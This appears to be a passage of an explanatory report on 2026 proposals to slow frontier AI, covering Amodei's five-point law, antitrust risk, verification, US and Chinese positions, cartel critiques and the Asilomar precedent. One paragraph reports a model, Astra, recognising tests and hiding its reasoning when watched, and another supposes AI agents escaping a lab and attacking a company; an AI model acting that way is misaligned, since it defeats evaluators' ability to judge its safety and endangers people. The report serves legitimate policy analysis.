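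The Accord does not limit how fast companies can build. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit do not slow the race. But Zuckerberg and Huang, who had not supported a slowdown, accepted outside checks on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the Accord also allows for its measures to become law later.

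### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would bind every frontier lab in the United States. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe what the labs would have to do:

1. Assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it inside the company.
2. Submit models to independent tests and audits, with the government able to block an unsafe one.
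3. Admit embedded evaluators.
4. Wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build a stronger one.
5. Meet set safety standards before training or releasing more capable models.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the wait. How much it slows a lab depends on how much the new model would speed up research, because the lab can keep working with its old model in the meantime. If the new model would double the speed of research, a lab that waits 75 days does half the research it otherwise would have, and so loses about five weeks. If it would make research ten times faster, the lab loses almost ten weeks. The rule therefore restrains a lab most when AI is improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei thinks people most need time.

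The safety standards could slow the race much more, since a lab that failed to meet them would have to stop until it did. But Amodei has offered only an outline of the law, and the effect would depend on standards that nobody has written. He would let states pass stricter laws and let people harmed by AI continue to sue. The law would not apply to labs in other countries.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, whatever the motive, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement between labs to limit the pace of AI development this way. Labs would face less legal risk if they did safety research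 together and each set its own timetable, but they would have no common limit on pace.

Felstead compares four ways of pausing, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

| How labs pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, without an understanding with the others | Little |
| Labs sign a contract to pause if a model proves dangerous | Considerable |
| Each lab promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any lab's model fails a test | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
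| A law requires the pause | None |

AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that some customers have already sued, claiming that the companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, used "moat-digging" to describe combining regulation with an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy that reassured companies they could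 share technical information about cyberattacks.

Similar guidance could help labs warn each other about a dangerous fault. It might not cover an agreement about how fast to build AI, and private plaintiffs could still sue, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains.

Clubic reports that experts disagree about antitrust law. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe help competition. But European regulators fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion. The carmakers had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Labs that agreed on a safety standard could face a similar charge if they also agreed not to exceed it. A statute would avoid most of these problems, so antitrust law is a stronger objection to a private deal than to a slowdown in general.

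### Checking who obeys

Inspectors could check some limits much more easily than others. Training a leading model takes about 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, a lab would need about 116,000 chips to finish in 100 days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 170 megawatts, as much as a small city. A country would find it hard to hide such a site from satellites, although it could try to spread the work over several smaller sites.

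*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check how people use them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers methods that one country can use alone and methods that need cooperation. Its scenario for combining them begins only after a warning shot, an accident alarming enough to make governments act.

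A limit on recursive self-improvement is harder to verify. From outside, a data centre full of agents doing AI research looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing, and neither government would want the other's inspectors to learn its secrets.

Even evaluators with access to a model may be unable to tell whether it is safe. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that OpenAI's Astra recognised tests about half the time, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. It is therefore easier for an evaluator to confirm that a lab waited 60 days than to confirm that its model is safe to use afterwards.

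Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a further problem because nobody can recall the copies or place an evaluator with everyone who has one. An agreement could still restrain the labs that train these models, because each new generation needs a large data centre. But if those labs don't join, a slowdown gains only as much time as the participants' lead over them. If the best open-weight models were nine months behind and the leading labs paused for a year, people could download an equally capable model after nine months and remove its safeguards.

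### Trump's refusal

Trump can veto a law and decide whether to negotiate a treaty, so his opposition matters more than any lab's. After Amodei's September essay, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies and that more guardrails could make the United States lose its lead, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, he added that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Altman tried a different appeal, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, as Alberto recounts.

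The government has some power, as it showed when it banned two Anthropic models in June. But a president's power to stop individual models gives no lab a reason to expect that its rivals will slow down too.

The public is more sympathetic to a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll quoted by josefely, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Congress remains divided, but some members want to go further than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. States could act without Trump's agreement, unless Congress took that power away. thezvi notes that some people tried to take it away in 2025 without putting any federal safety law in its place.

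### What China has said and done

China had reasons to be suspicious of Amodei's plan, which combines cooperation with continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Alberto, who quotes that passage, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi. China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" could disrupt efforts to govern AI.

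Yet China did not reject international rules altogether. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi suggested a global pact on AI governance and urged countries to support open-source AI, according to Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA*. Open-source AI would spread the technology's benefits but make any limit harder to enforce.

The two governments have since started talking. After Trump and Xi met in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei praised the hotline in November. That month the leaders met again in Shenzhen, where Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to China's account, reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the countries should keep AI "always under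 human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

These talks weaken the claim that China will never cooperate, but they have not produced a limit on what either country's labs may build. A hotline could still help. If agents escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese company, a quick warning might keep China from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. Regular reports would also give both governments evidence of a shared danger.

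People who want a deal disagree about what would persuade China to accept one. Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while negotiating. Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious. A pause would be a more convincing signal, but it would use up some of the lead that gives the United States time to negotiate.

### Whether the leading labs would write the rules

Karpf asks who should set the pace, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a company could benefit from restraining itself. Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily, then asks governments to impose them on its competitors. If the competitors find this more burdensome than Anthropic does, Anthropic gains. This tactic is known as raising rivals' costs.

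The article compares this to "bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase for the illegal sellers and moral campaigners who both benefited from bans on alcohol. It argues that Anthropic acts as both. According to Clubic, David Sacks goes further and calls the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel.

Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent this, but critics question their independence too. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset its client, though these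 ties do not show that either organisation has hidden anything. A law could require the government to choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee on every frontier lab.

The charge of self-interest fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. It fits audits well, because they cost small companies a larger share of their income. It fits a waiting period less well if the rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, because that would hurt the leader most. If Anthropic were three months ahead and had to wait 90 days, a rival could use that time to catch up. If every company had to wait equally, the leader would keep its place, so it would be more willing to accept the rule and its challengers would have good reason to object.

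A statute would also let elected lawmakers, rather than the labs, choose the limits. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate policy of its own. A vague law might therefore lead labs to write documents without changing what they do.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects to the regulator itself. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Courts could review these officials' decisions, and the law could require them to publish their reasons. Those protections would slow an abusive official but could also delay a necessary shutdown order.

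### A precedent from biology

Scientists have paused promising research by agreement before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Researchers generally complied.

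In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that set precautions according to each experiment's risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, then relaxed them as researchers found the experiments less dangerous than they had feared.

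Amodei's proposed safety standards similarly set stricter requirements for more dangerous models. Asilomar also suggests that competitors will accept a pause if it is short (Berg's pause lasted about seven months), covers specific work and leads to a decision about what happens next.

The biologists had less to lose than AI labs do. Most worked at universities and relied on public grants, so a funding agency could punish anyone who broke its guidelines. Genentech, which pioneered the commercial use of the technique, was not founded until 1976. AI labs answer to investors and already have billions of dollars in revenue at stake. By doing their experiments under containment, the biologists also learned that most were safe, but a superintelligence might not stay contained while people studied it.

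Asilomar also did not restrain a determined government. The participants left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was then building a secret programme to develop them. It had signed a treaty that banned these weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors who could have found the programme.
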